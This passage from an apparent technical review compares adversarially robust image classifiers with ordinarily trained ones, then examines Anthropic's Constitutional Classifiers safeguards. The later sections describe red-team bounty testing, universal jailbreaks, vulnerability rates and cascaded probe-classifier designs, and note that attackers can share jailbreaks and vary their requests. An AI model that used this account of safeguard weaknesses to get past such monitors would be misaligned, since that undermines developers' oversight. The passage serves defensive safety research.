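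Enforcing the constraint exactly on every example in a small training set can lower both standard and robust accuracy on new inputs. The theory behind this result covers only linear models with Gaussian features, but small networks trained on carefully cleaned MNIST digits also became more robust with early stopping.

### Predictions for larger datasets and models

The explanations lead to different predictions about the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and robust training. Some entries below are inferences, because several of the papers analyse only robustness.

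| Suspected cause | With more data | With a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Gap shrinks towards zero | Little change once the model can represent the robust solution |
| Too much computation needed | Gap remains | Gap remains without a better algorithm |
| Unsuitable robust loss | Gap remains with the usual loss, closes with SCORE | Little change |
| Too few parameters | Gap may grow if the model stays the same size | Gap shrinks |
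| Exact fitting of training data | Harm fades as examples outnumber features | Harm may grow without regularisation |
| Conflict within the data distribution | Gap levels off above zero | Gap levels off above zero |

Separation between classes implies only that the gap could close, not how much data or what training method would close it.

Adding images narrowed the gap in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which suggests a shortage of data rather than a shortage of parameters. The results don't yet show whether the gap would disappear with more data or level off at a point or two. A gap of 4.6 points remained after adding 500,000 unlabelled images, but this doesn't settle the question, because the labels assigned to those images were imperfect and the images came from a somewhat different source. A clearer test would increase labelled data and model size together, at a fixed perturbation budget,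 until the gap either vanished or stopped shrinking.

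## The measured cost in image classifiers and language-model safeguards

Papers on robust training usually report a network's standard accuracy but rarely what the same network would have scored with ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much robust training reduced accuracy. Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, makes this comparison for 186 image classifiers from RobustBench. The measured loss depends heavily on which ordinarily trained network is used as the baseline.

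### The gap in standard accuracy

The table gives averages for each combination of dataset and perturbation budget. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the robust models are less accurate on unmodified images.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
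| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related network as a proxy. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for highly robust models, is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The larger network would probably score higher with ordinary training, so this proxy understates the standard accuracy lost to robustness.

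On CIFAR-100, the proxies seem to exaggerate the loss in standard accuracy. The most robust model has 75.13% standard accuracy and a reported gap of −20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the proxy's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier test, so the baseline was probably taken from the wrong dataset. Against the 80.75% that WideResNet-28-10 scores on CIFAR-100, the gap would be 5.6 points. The average over exact matches, −13.96, is more reliable than −17.47, but it covers only ten models.

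Exact matches can also understate the cost. The ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, although better recipes exist for some of these networks. About a quarter of the robust models in the first row were trained on extra data that their baselines generally lacked.

The best standard model is a biased baseline in the other direction, because it may be larger and may have seen far more images. Bunzel also excluded models that the source leaderboard marks as using extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%. That score belongs to CoCa, which its developers pretrained on billions of images, so the leaderboard's marking is unreliable.

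The ten most robust models for each budget give a better idea of what the strongest methods cost:

| Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy, top ten | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Most robust model: standard accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
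| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In all four rows, the ten most robust models have higher standard accuracy than the average robust model. For CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the difference is six points. Within a single method such as TRADES, more robustness usually means less standard accuracy, but the research that produced the strongest models improved both.

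The most robust model in the first row fails on about a quarter of test images. It misclassifies 6.4% without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 18.3%. Closing the gap in standard accuracy would remove at most the 6.4%, so most of the model's violations of the per-example constraint would remain.

### Data and model size

Robust models now give up less standard accuracy than they used to. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% standard accuracy and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, while the best standard model improved only from 87.54% to 91.0%. The newest RobustBench model in Bunzel's study dates from 2024, so these averages exclude later methods.

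Generated training images are one likely reason. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists two CIFAR-100 networks with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The one from 2020 has 69.15% standard accuracy and 36.88% robust accuracy. The one from 2023, whose developers added images from a diffusion model to the training data, has 75.22% and 42.67%. The architecture can't explain the gain of about six points on both measures, but other parts of the training may also have changed.

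Larger networks also raise standard accuracy under adversarial training, but they raise it under ordinary training as well. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, adversarially trained two networks on CIFAR-10. The small ResNet-18 had 82.92% standard and 46.74% robust accuracy, and the larger WideResNet-28-10 had 87.49% and 50.96%. In Bunzel's baselines, the same architectures with ordinary training had 93.02% and 96.0% standard accuracy. The larger network gained 4.6 points of standard accuracy under adversarial training, but the gap to ordinary training narrowed only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

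Making a network larger also doesn't automatically help. When Bai and colleagues enlarged a TRADES network without changing its training schedule, neither standard nor robust accuracy improved. They suspect the old schedule didn't suit the larger network.

### Mixing two classifiers

MixedNUTS combines two already trained networks, one robust and one standard, without changing how either is trained. It relies on a finding by Bai and colleagues that many robust networks are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, even when the inputs they classify correctly have been attacked and the inputs they misclassify have not.

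Let $p_k$ be the probability that the robust network gives class $k$, after an adjustment described below. The standard network casts a single vote for its preferred class. The mixed score of class $k$ is

$$\alpha\,p_k+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf 1[\text{standard network prefers } k].$$

Suppose that an attacker has fooled the standard network into voting for a wrong class $k$. The correct class $y$ still wins if $\alpha p_y>\alpha p_k+(1-\alpha)$, which means

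$$p_y-p_k>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For CIFAR-100, $\alpha$ is 0.986, so the right-hand side is about 0.014. So the standard network determines the prediction only when the robust network gives its top classes nearly equal scores.

Before mixing, MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's scores by pushing small ones towards zero and raising the rest to a power. This turns low-confidence answers into near ties, while high-confidence answers keep a clear lead. A search over a few hundred settings picks the one that lets the standard network correct as many as possible of the robust network's mistakes on unattacked images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the chosen setting must also leave at least 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack with a lead large enough to decide the mixed prediction.

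| Dataset | Robust network alone: standard / robust accuracy | MixedNUTS: standard / robust accuracy | Standard network alone: standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 98.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 91.38% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 86.18% |

The trade-off is best on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On both CIFAR datasets, the mixture keeps about 98.0% of the robust network's accuracy under attack, below the 98.5% target. The search checks its constraint on a small sample of images and with attacks aimed only at the robust network, which may explain the shortfall. The constraint applies to a share of images, so it does not protect any particular image.

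MixedNUTS is 4.31 points less accurate than the best standard CIFAR-10 model, which scores 99.5%. Bunzel gives the gap as 4.27 points, the smallest in the study for the $\ell_\infty$ budget, but that is the gap for an earlier mixed classifier with 95.23% accuracy. MixedNUTS runs two networks, which takes about 25% more computation than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

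### Changing the training

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, also start from two specialists but end with one network of the usual size. They train one copy of the network on unmodified images and another on attacked images. A third copy takes no training steps of its own, and its weights are a running average of the other two:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{std}}\big).$$

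For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the specialists train separately. After that, both periodically restart from the averaged weights, which keeps them close enough for averaging to work. Each specialist can have its own learning rate and other settings, whereas ordinary adversarial training has to use one set of settings as a compromise between both goals. A theorem in the paper bounds the averaged network's error, but it assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

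*Robust Alignment* keeps a single network and varies how strongly training attacks each image. It defines fragile training images as those that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images barely affected the final robustness, and a suitable weak attack improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

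The method therefore uses weak attacks on fragile images. It also adds a consistency term. For this term, it makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping, then attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should match its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

The table compares each method with adversarial training in the same paper. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

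| Method | Dataset and network | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Standard accuracy, new method | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist++ | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 89.09% | 44.37% | 46.07% |
| Generalist++ | CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32% | 91.03% | 46.11% | 52.91% |
| Generalist++ | CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74% | 66.66% | 25.64% | 26.86% |
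| Generalist++ | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 65.48% | 34.96% | 35.88% |
| Robust Alignment | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| Robust Alignment | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% |

Generalist++ cuts the gap in standard accuracy from 8.7 points to 3.9, measured against Bunzel's baseline of 93.02% for ResNet-18. Its gains are much smaller on ImageNet.

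Some of the improvement may come from averaging weights, which helps even without a second specialist. The Generalist++ comparison doesn't include adversarial training with only weight averaging added. *Robust Alignment* tests this on a similar small network and reports 83.50% standard and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Generalist++ ResNet-18 has 5.6 points more standard accuracy but 3.8 points less robust accuracy, so part of the difference may reflect a different balance between the two.

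In the same comparison, a version of Robust Alignment that also averages weights reached 82.76% and 51.65%. The strongest earlier method, RPAT, reached 82.27% and 50.75%, so the latest gain on this network is less than a percentage point on each measure.

Robust Alignment's treatment of fragile images also moves away from the per-example constraint, which would require full robustness even on those images. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) relax the requirement more widely by training on the attacked version of only half the images in each batch and leaving the rest unmodified.

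### False refusals in language-model safeguards

Some AI developers use classifiers to screen conversations with a language model and block dangerous ones. Making such a classifier robust causes it to block more harmless requests and use more computation. The attacker may write anything, with no norm bound on the input. A classifier can block every harmful request by blocking all requests, so requiring it to block every harmful one means little without a limit on refusals.

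*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Another language model generates the classifiers' training examples, guided by a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons.

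Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers for breaking the first version of the safeguard. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the protected model answering all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But the safeguard refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

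A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The human testers, who spent thousands of hours on their attacks, never attacked this version, so their results can't be combined with these figures. This version also covered only chemical weapons. Another version of the improved classifiers, which covered the original, wider list of topics, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

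The 0.38-point increase was measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Given sampling error alone, the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student may get far more of them than the average user.

The blocking thresholds were set to the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives under fixed limits on several sets of test queries. This has the same form as DALE's training problem, which minimizes adversarial loss while keeping standard loss under a cap.

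### Making the safeguard cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Computation is relative to the first design, not to the language model itself.

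| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

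The savings come from using the expensive classifier rarely. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per conversation, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1+q\,c_2.$$

In the third design, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and sends it about 10% of traffic. With $c_2=1$, the average compute is $0.33+0.10=0.43$. The last design replaces the first classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the average is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. For those conversations, the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which tend to make different mistakes.

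If the first design still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the language model, the last design would add less than 1%. The last design refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, or 500 per million, and some of those requests were presumably harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their first design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new techniques.

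As with image classifiers, better methods have both reduced the cost and improved robustness, though the size of the robustness gain is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

### A low rate, not a guarantee

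Neither paper claims that the safeguard blocks every attack. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust" and report how often testers found vulnerabilities. No tester in the reward programme found an attack that made either of the last two designs answer all eight questions in the required detail. But expert testers outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third design.

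The developers argue that a low rate is acceptable because serious misuse requires many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a complex process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all $N$ steps is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

Independence is a strong assumption. An attack that works on one question may well work on others, which is why universal jailbreaks are dangerous. The steps may also differ in difficulty, as the target questions did. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

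### Forecasting rare failures

Developers would like to use tests like these to predict failures across far more conversations than anyone can test, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts is too little to estimate the rate precisely. If attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 7.8 million to one in 36,000, or about 13 to 2,800 expected discoveries in 100 million similar attempts.

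Counting failures also wastes information, because a request that gets a safe answer may have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. A developer can estimate that chance for each request in a sample, either by generating many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to specific answers. The developer can then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the sample to a larger number of requests with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to predict rare floods.

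Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.03% chance. If the highest risk keeps tripling with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of a million will have about a 0.8% chance. No request in the sample was that risky, so the forecast depends on the pattern continuing.

That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary use, and the developer can check it by using a small test to predict the results of a larger one. Attackers can make it false by changing the kind of request they send. They can also share jailbreaks. The first person to find one may need hundreds of thousands of attempts, but someone who copies it may need only one attempt, until the developer notices and blocks it.
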